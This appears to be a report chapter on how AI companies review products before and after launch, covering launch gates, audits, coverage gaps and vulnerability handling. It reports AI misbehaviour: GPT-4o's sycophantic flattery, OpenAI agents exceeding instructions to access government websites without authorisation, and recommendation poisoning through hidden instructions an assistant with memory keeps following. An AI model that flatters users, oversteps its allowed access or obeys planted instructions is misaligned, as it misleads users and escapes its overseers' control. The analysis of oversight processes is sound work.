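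A launch can also avoid a gate because someone says the gate doesn't apply. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same lawsuit that Sam Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Gizmodo's summary adds that when Murati asked OpenAI's general counsel, he was "confused" about where Altman had got that impression. Murati now runs another AI company, so she is not a disinterested witness, but she was under oath. If only signed exemptions had counted, she would not have had to rely on anyone's word.

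At Google, the dispute was about whether reviewers could block a release. In April 2023 the New York Times reported that two reviewers had recommended blocking Bard, Google's first public chatbot. According to people familiar with the process, their director removed the recommendation from the risk evaluation and played down the risks. The director replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had left out. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such debates.

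Both accounts agree that the director changed the document. If her account is right, the review was advisory and someone else made the launch decision. But the public could use Bard whether Google called it an experiment or a product, so the label was a poor reason to limit what reviewers could say. Google could have kept the reviewers' text and added the director's objections, so that whoever decided on the launch could see that the specialists disagreed.

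### Launches that companies delayed or limited

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that users can search their past activity. Security researchers found that malicious software could easily read what an early version stored. Microsoft made the feature optional and promised stronger protection. In June, days before the first computers with Recall were due on sale, it pulled the feature from the launch and moved it to a testing programme. It did not release Recall to the general public until April 2025. Microsoft was evidently willing to postpone a prominent feature, but the delay is weak evidence that its internal gate worked, because the pressure came from outsiders after the announcement.

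Microsoft's handling of Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, is better evidence of an internal check. In July 2025, shortly before Grok 4 came out, the Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler views on the social network X. Microsoft's testers spent the month attacking the new model, and a source called some of the early reports "very ugly", according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Microsoft then offered the model to selected customers in a private preview rather than opening it to everyone on Foundry. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, contrasts this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which chief executive Satya Nadella had hurried through testing earlier that year. The same process can evidently be quick or slow depending on what senior executives want. It may also have been easier to limit another company's model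 than one of Microsoft's own.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company had to balance persistence against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Beaumont calls the decision on Astra a delay, but the headline of the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests a cancellation.

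This is strong evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop a major release for safety reasons, but weaker evidence of a gate as defined here. The company announced the decision under heavy public scrutiny, a day before AI executives met President Trump, and the report does not show whether anyone could have blocked the launch if senior management had wanted to go ahead.

Lawyers can also hold a product back. In June 2026, Microsoft kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from its own employees while its legal team examined how long Anthropic might keep their data. According to NewsX, Microsoft had already made the model available to GitHub Copilot and Foundry customers. The lawyers were protecting Microsoft's data, and customers could decide about their own. The case suggests that a company finds it easier to delay a release when it would bear the harm itself.

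### The case for and against a hard gate

The main argument for a hard gate is accountability. If a named person must approve a launch, the company can later ask what that person knew and why they said yes. If reviewers can only advise, they can say they gave a warning, and the product team can say nobody told it to stop.

A gate also gives reviewers influence long before launch. A product team is more likely to accept an early request for another test if the same reviewers can block the finished product. They may rarely need to block one, but the team has to believe they could. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. If so, a team there had little reason to take early requests seriously.

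The most obvious drawback of a launch gate is delay. If a gate holds each of 2,500 releases for a week, it will delay some that would have made people safer, such as a better filter for an assistant already in use. A company can reduce these delays with a fast route for urgent fixes, provided someone checks afterwards that they were urgent.

A gate at the end of development can also uncover a problem after it has become expensive to fix. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, testers often worked so late in development that their findings could change little about the design. Adding earlier checkpoints, rather than removing the gate, would make the design safer, as long as passing them did not guarantee final approval.

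The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers face pressure to approve. Once a company has fixed a launch date, a refusal upsets everyone who has planned around it, and a reviewer may start looking for reasons to say yes. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI knew that its safety team would have little time to test the model. According to Sun Journal, a company representative said the team and senior executives had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. The team also rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

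The fallback was a good idea because it let OpenAI reject the newer version without delaying the launch. It did not give testers more time to find problems, though, and a fixed date makes it tempting to assume that they have looked long enough because they found nothing.

Reviewers must also be able to refuse to approve a release without fearing for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The researchers said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals may have that effect on colleagues who do not know the details. Making a committee responsible for refusals would protect individual reviewers but make it harder to hold any one person accountable.

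These arguments support a hard gate for products that could do serious harm or would be difficult to withdraw, but not a senior approver for every minor feature. For low-risk products, software could block any release with missing tests, and specialists could check a sample of the rest.

### What a low refusal rate can mean

Microsoft's account of its release reviews does not include the number of launches the company refused or allowed with a waiver. The refusal rate alone would be hard to interpret anyway. For example, two companies could each review 1,000 products a year and refuse five, yet have very different launch gates.

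| Outcome | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as submitted | 600 | 985 |
| Approved after required changes | 300 | 8 |
| Approved with a waiver | 15 | 2 |
| Withdrawn by the product team | 80 | 0 |
| Refused | 5 | 5 |

Both companies refuse 0.5 per cent of products, but reviewers at Company A changed or helped to stop far more of them. Company B's gate may approve almost anything, or its teams may get excellent early advice and fix their products before submitting them. To tell these apart, Company B could have independent specialists review a random sample of approved products again. It could also submit ten mock products with known serious flaws and count how many get through. If reviewers approved seven of the ten, a weak gate would be enough to explain the low refusal rate.

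The number of refusals also depends on how a company labels its decisions. Some reviewers may record "not yet" as a delay, while others would record it as a refusal. Microsoft's private preview of Grok 4 would count as an approval in one system and a partial refusal in another. A company should not set a target for refusals, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless products.

### Outside checks on internal gates

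An outside auditor can check some of this without taking over the launch decision. The most established way is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. Microsoft obtained certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat in early 2025, and Google has obtained it for its Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace.

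According to Microsoft, the certificate confirms that an independent party has validated its framework for managing the risks and opportunities of those products. This is useful evidence that procedures exist and that an outsider has examined them, but it does not establish that each new feature is safe. The certificate also applies only to the named products, so a customer can learn little from a Copilot certificate about an unrelated Microsoft application. Microsoft helped develop the standard, as companies often do with technical standards, but this gives critics a reason to ask whether its requirements are strict enough.

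To test a launch gate directly, an auditor would start from a list of products that had reached users and look for an approval dated before each release. Starting from the company's list of approvals would miss any product that never went through the gate. An audit that started from releases could have caught the test of GPT-4 in India, if the list included limited tests as well as full launches. The auditor would also need to see refusals, waivers and exemptions, and to interview reviewers whose advice managers had rejected.

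Outside auditing is about to become more common in the United States. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.

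The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards arrive. If the standards require a record of every refusal and waiver, auditors could check whether a safety team has the power to stop a launch. If they require only that a team exists, a company could comply with a team that only gives advice. Microsoft, which has published the most about its own reviews, is not among the six companies, so the accord's deadlines do not apply to it.

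In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). An auditor who reports after a launch could not enforce such a condition. Enforcing it would take an outside body with the power to block a release, which neither ISO certification nor the deadlines announced in December provide.

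## What review misses and how companies find out

A product can pass every step from the inventory to the launch gate and still fail in use. The company then has to work out which step failed, because the remedy depends on it. More testing won't help if nobody registered the product, and a better inventory won't help if reviewers saw the problem and approved the product anyway.

### Six kinds of coverage gap

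| Kind of gap | How an investigator can recognise it |
|---|---|
| Never registered | The inventory had no entry for the product, feature or use on the day of release |
| Sorted too low | The entry existed, but correct answers or better rules would have sent the product to a heavier review |
| Tested for the wrong risks | The product got the right level of review, but no test covered the behaviour that failed |
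| Wrongly approved | Reviewers had evidence of the problem and approved the product anyway, or they approved a rule that allowed the harm |
| Changed after approval | The current version fails when testers repeat the incident, but the approved version does not |
| Unsafe in combination | Each part works as intended alone, and the failure appears only when they are connected |

Suppose a family shares an account, and the assistant that remembers symptoms tells a teenager about a parent's medicine. If the team saw memory as a minor setting and never listed it, the inventory was incomplete. If the team listed the feature but wrote that it held no health data, triage ranked its risk too low. Clinicians may have tested the medical answers thoroughly while nobody tried a shared account, in which case the company tested for the wrong risks. If a tester reported the problem and an executive judged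 it too rare to matter, the approval was wrong. If the company added shared accounts six months later, the product changed after approval. Memory and shared accounts may also have each worked as intended but been unsafe in combination.

One incident can therefore reveal several gaps, and an investigator should record them all. The company has to keep a copy of the approved version, including its model, instructions, tools and filters, so that testers can find out whether a later change was responsible. They also need to run that version many times. If the current version fails once in 100 tries, the approved one must get through about 300 without a failure before testers can be reasonably sure that it was safer.

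### What the documented cases show

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, are a clear public case of testing for the wrong risks. Soon after Google released them to all US users in May 2024, people began posting strange answers they had received. An answer about how many rocks to eat was based on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Another answer, to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza, came from a discussion forum.

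Google's *AI Overviews* explains that the company had done red teaming, evaluated samples of typical searches and tried the feature on a share of real traffic. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, so a sample of typical searches would not have included the question. But red teamers could have found the underlying weakness, that the system could mistake jokes for advice, without guessing that question. Google doesn't say whether any of them found it before launch. If they did, this was also a wrong approval.

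Google found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million different searches that produced a summary. This figure covers potentially harmful or obscene content, so it may leave out many answers that were merely wrong. Public reports could exaggerate the problem, because some of the most alarming screenshots, including one about smoking while pregnant, were fake.

Meta's chatbot rules are the best-documented case of a wrong approval. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Staff and contractors used it to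 build and train the products, so a tester who followed it would have passed conversations that should have failed.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". The public record shows that reviewers approved the document, but not whether they overlooked these passages or read and accepted them. Meta could ask specialists to approve each part separately if the reviewers overlooked the passages, but if they accepted them, it needs different reviewers or a way for someone else to object.

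OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows that review can miss a problem when no test covers it and when good results elsewhere outweigh testers' concerns. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledges that it had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the other tests looked good, as did A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the responses. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the positive user ratings persuaded the company to launch, and it went back to an earlier version a few days later.

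The missing test means OpenAI tested for the wrong risks, and the testers' unease is some evidence that the approval was wrong too. The A/B tests were weak evidence of safety because people often like flattery, so a sycophantic model could score well on them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

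Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot are harder to classify. Companies use audit logs to see who has opened which file. In July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, found that the log recorded nothing if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. The researcher came across the problem by accident, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, so employees could have triggered it without meaning to. The public accounts don't show whether Microsoft never tested the log with such requests or an update broke it. Pistachio also says that Michael Bargury, the technology chief of another security firm, had disclosed the flaw a year earlier. If so, Microsoft also failed to act on a warning.

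In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using emails marked confidential, even though their companies had set a rule to prevent this. The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes checking Sent Items as a seemingly easy test and raises the question of whether the fault had always existed or came with a change. The answer would show whether Microsoft's tests were incomplete or the product changed after approval. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's public incident notices omit when the defect began and how many customers it affected.

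The clearest documented example of a change after approval comes from ordinary software, where merging consumer and business keys into one list helped hackers get into Exchange Online in 2023.

Microsoft describes an attack that exploits an unsafe combination of features, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A web page offers a "summarize with AI" button whose link contains hidden instructions, such as always to favour a certain company's products. An assistant with memory may keep following them after the user has left the page. The danger comes from connecting two ordinary features, links that fill in a request and assistants that remember preferences. The research doesn't identify a particular product in which reviewers missed this problem.

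None of these incidents is confirmed to involve a product that nobody registered or that triage rated as less risky than it was. Outsiders would struggle to identify such a case because they can't see a company's inventory or risk ratings. The early test of GPT-4 in India comes closest, but the failure there was a skipped approval.

Users, customers, journalists or outside researchers exposed all five of the AI product failures described here. Companies may often find their own mistakes too, but they have little reason to publicise the ones they fix, so the public cases can't show which kind of gap is most common.

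### Why approved products drift

An approval applies to a product as it was on a particular day. Replacing the model is the most obvious way to make the approval out of date. A new model may follow the application's instructions differently and stop asking people with calf pain whether they have travelled recently. Its average score for health answers could still rise despite the loss of this safeguard.

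Mistakes can do more harm when an assistant gains new tools. An assistant that misreads an email can write a poor summary, but if it can also send emails, the same misreading may lead it to send private information to a stranger. Memory lets a problem carry over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

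When a product adds a language, filters that developers tuned mainly in English can work less well, and what counts as a good answer may also change. For example, a health assistant needs the right emergency number and the local names of medicines. Google expands its models and products around the world in phases, partly to allow time for safety work on different languages and regions.

The users may change even if the product doesn't. A health service tested with adults may attract teenagers, and publicity can bring in people who want to make a product fail. After the first strange AI Overviews spread online, Google saw nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce more of them. Products that draw on the web can also give different answers when somebody publishes a new page, even if the team hasn't changed the software.

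### When to review a product again

A company can schedule another review after a fixed time, after certain types of change, or when monitoring picks up a warning sign.

| Rule for re-review | What it catches well | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date | Slow drift and forgotten products | A harmful change soon after the last review | Reviews of products that have hardly changed |
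| By type of change | New models, tools, memory and languages | Changes that nobody thought important, and changes in users or web content | Many reviews at once when a shared model changes |
| By monitoring signal | Failures that nobody predicted | Failures that nobody notices or reports | Some users are harmed before the review starts |

Fixed review dates are the easiest rule to enforce, but they can leave a harmful change unreviewed for months. If a company reviews each product once a year and a harmful change is equally likely on any day, an average of six months will pass before the next review. Reviewing twice a year would cut the average delay to three months, but a company with 2,500 products would have to do 5,000 reviews a year instead of 2,500.

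A rule based on changes responds sooner, but the company must decide which changes count. Microsoft's previous Standard did not count a new model. A stricter rule could overwhelm reviewers when a model used in 300 products changes. The company could run automated tests on all 300 and have people examine the products whose results changed. Microsoft's marketing staff do something similar with an agent that answers customers' questions on its websites. They run automated tests of safety and of whether answers match their sources, and halt deployment if the results fall below a set threshold. Such tests catch only the failures they check for. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update before release but had no test for sycophancy, which turned out to be the problem.

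Signals can reveal failures that the tests leave out, but they work much better for popular products. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations and one in 100 affected users reports it. These rates are invented. With ten million conversations a day, the company would get

10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 report a day

A product with 10,000 conversations a day would get one report about every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Complaints are therefore a poor safeguard for the hundreds of small products a large company may run. They are also a poor way to find wrong answers that look right, because users may never notice the error.

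Software that searches usage logs can fill part of this gap even when nobody complains. A Microsoft system searches Microsoft 365 Copilot logs for prompt injection, misuse of memory and attempts to wear down safeguards over a long conversation. These are all signs of an attack, so the system may miss an ordinary conversation that ends in bad medical advice.

The three rules miss different problems, so a company has good reason to use them together. Changes to models, tools, memory, languages and age groups should trigger tests immediately, and signals can reveal problems nobody foresaw. A yearly review then mainly covers small products that rarely change or attract complaints.

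### How reports from outside return to the process

People outside Microsoft send suspected flaws to its Security Response Center. Staff there compare each report with published definitions and try to reproduce the problem, and the company then develops a fix. In 2025 the centre received more than 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the submissions concerned AI, and many of the full cases turned out not to be problems under its definitions, so these figures don't give the share of AI reports that proved correct.

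| Outcome of cases in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Outside the definitions: not a vulnerability | 28.0% |
| Outside the definitions: not a safety harm | 7.4% |
| Staff could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% |
| AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| Information disclosure (revealing data to the wrong person) | 21.3% |
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else) | 7.8% |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra access) | 5.6% |
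| Remote code execution (running an attacker's program) | 5.0% |
| Tampering (changing data without permission) | 2.1% |
| Security feature bypass (getting round a protection) | 1.9% |
| Denial of service (making a product unavailable) | 0.6% |
| Repudiation (actions that leave no reliable record) | 0.1% |
| Defence in depth (a chance to add further protection) | 2.7% |

Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and calls the shares "directional rather than precise". About 40 per cent of the cases were not a vulnerability, not a safety harm or not reproducible. Familiar kinds of security flaw, from information disclosure to repudiation, add up to about 44 per cent, more than three times the share for AI-derived harm.

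*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared the policies of 264 companies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most incidents concerned content safety rather than security flaws. Security reports and the incident database are both selective because different people contribute to them. A security response centre attracts security researchers, while the database relies on journalists and members of the public, who are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a stolen password. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot is more likely to press the thumbs-down button than to file a security report, so a company has to combine these channels to see the full range of problems.

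Some companies make it hard to report flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the 264 companies had no public channel for doing so, although only 8 per cent of those that provide AI models lacked one. In their policies, 18 per cent mentioned AI. Among policies that dealt with particular AI problems, 71 per cent accepted reports of prompt injection, 45 per cent accepted harmful or unsafe outputs, and 27 per cent accepted jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round a model's safeguards. Only 17 per cent accepted reports of hallucinations, which are invented facts, so a researcher who finds a dangerous one may have nowhere to report it.

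Once Microsoft accepts a case, staff can follow one of 13 playbooks, which are written procedures for different kinds of incident. The playbooks give the response centre, product teams and lawyers a common process, which staff practise in simulated incidents. Microsoft then uses the cases to change its safeguards. In 2025 it saw more attacks on coding assistants and more instructions hidden in audio, images and QR codes. Testers can add such attacks to the standard tests for every product, which may be the most valuable use of an outside report.

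In the audit-log case, the process worked in part. Microsoft fixed the flaw and, in an investigation that appears to concern the same problem, searched more than 90 million security logs. It found no evidence of customer harm or confirmed exploitation. Pistachio was unhappy with how Microsoft handled the report. Copilot's behaviour changed while the official status still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the problem, and Microsoft said it did not plan to tell customers. Microsoft's search doesn't fully answer this complaint, because even if nobody exploited the flaw, a hospital that needs a complete record of who opened patients' files might have gaps in it without knowing.

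### What severity scales leave out

Response teams use a severity scale, which Microsoft calls a "bug bar", to decide which reports matter most. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced Microsoft's bug bar for AI. In the current version, Microsoft rates security flaws by their effect and also considers how easy they are to exploit. A hidden instruction that lets an attacker steal another user's data is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "important" if the victim has to click on something. Using a confidential model's answers to copy it is also critical, but copying a public model this way is rated low.

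The scale works much less well for other kinds of problem:

- Harmful content gets no severity rating. Staff mark it only as in or out of scope for investigation.
- Getting a product to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that steer it, does not count as a vulnerability.
- For harmful content, Microsoft concentrates on finished services, not experimental or internal ones.
- The response centre cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material, which people must send through other channels. Its figures will therefore leave out one of the most serious harms.

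A related guide for engineers, from Microsoft, covers only intentional attacks on machine learning systems, so accidental failures fall outside it.

The content categories also have gaps. "Information integrity" covers false or incomplete content created with intent to deceive, but a wrong answer about calf pain is usually an accident and doesn't fit neatly into any other category either. Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive and invites reports about safety and social harm, so staff could still investigate such an answer. But without severity ratings, an insult and encouragement to commit suicide are both "in scope", and staff have to set priorities by some other means.

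Security flaws are easier to rate because an engineer can often tell what an attacker gains from one, while the harm from an answer depends on who reads it and what they do next. A company could still rate content by the worst likely injury, the number of people exposed and how vulnerable they are. These ratings would be rough, but many security ratings are too.

Severity ratings are intended to set priorities for engineers, but they also affect whether customers and the public learn about a flaw. Microsoft told Pistachio that it would not list the audit-log flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because it was rated "important", not "critical", and customers did not need to install anything.

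A scale based on attackers may also understate a broken promise. After the confidential-email fault, Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. That means the fault did not expose emails to strangers. But customers had set a rule to keep confidential emails away from Copilot, and for several weeks the rule did not work.

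One rule from Microsoft's severity scale for Windows would be useful for AI. If an attacker can combine a flaw with something the software does by design to cause a more serious kind of harm, Microsoft rates the flaw at the more serious level. For AI recommendation poisoning, this would mean rating a hidden instruction by what it can do in an assistant with memory, not by its effect on a single summary.

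### Measures a company could publish

Counts of reviews and reports show how busy a company is. Four other measures would say more about what its process misses.

| Measure | Definition | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the inventory reviewed | Products with an up-to-date review, divided by all products in the inventory | Leave products off the list, or count a short questionnaire as a review |
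| Share of incidents in low-risk products | Incidents in products that triage had rated low-risk, divided by all incidents | Raise a product's rating after an incident, or close reports as "not a safety harm" |
| Time to re-review | Days from a significant change or warning sign to a completed review | Start the clock late, or leave out unfinished reviews |
| Waivers granted | Launches allowed with a requirement unmet, listed by requirement | Turn requirements into recommendations, or cover many products with one waiver |

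The figures that Microsoft, Google and Salesforce give for their review work don't include any of the four measures. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews could be the numerator of the first measure, but the company doesn't publish the number of products that should have been reviewed. Claims of full coverage, such as Adobe's and SAP's, would be more informative if the companies also published how many unregistered products they found each year.

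The share of incidents that come from low-risk products should be read alongside the number of products in each group. In the earlier worked example, triage sent 330 products to specialists and left 2,170 in the low-risk group. If the specialists' group then had 60 incidents and the low-risk group had 40, low-risk products would account for 40 per cent of incidents. Triage would still be separating the products fairly well, because there would be about 18 incidents for every 100 products in the specialists' group and fewer than two for every 100 in the low-risk group. The company should still look hardest at severe incidents in the low-risk group, because specialists might have prevented them.

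The time a re-review takes depends largely on the date a company counts from. Microsoft's response to the audit-log flaw shows the problem, although it was a repair and not a re-review. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August 2025, 44 days after Pistachio reported the flaw on 4 July but more than a year after Bargury's disclosure. A company should therefore publish its starting point, the median time and the number of cases still open. The median alone would look good if staff finished the easy cases quickly and left the hard ones open.

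Waivers are the most difficult measure to interpret, because one company may report more of them than another only because it keeps better records. A company that reports none may have met every requirement, or its teams may have stopped asking for waivers. The audit of launched products that can reveal a bypassed gate would also help distinguish these cases, if the auditor checked each product against the requirements in force on its launch day.
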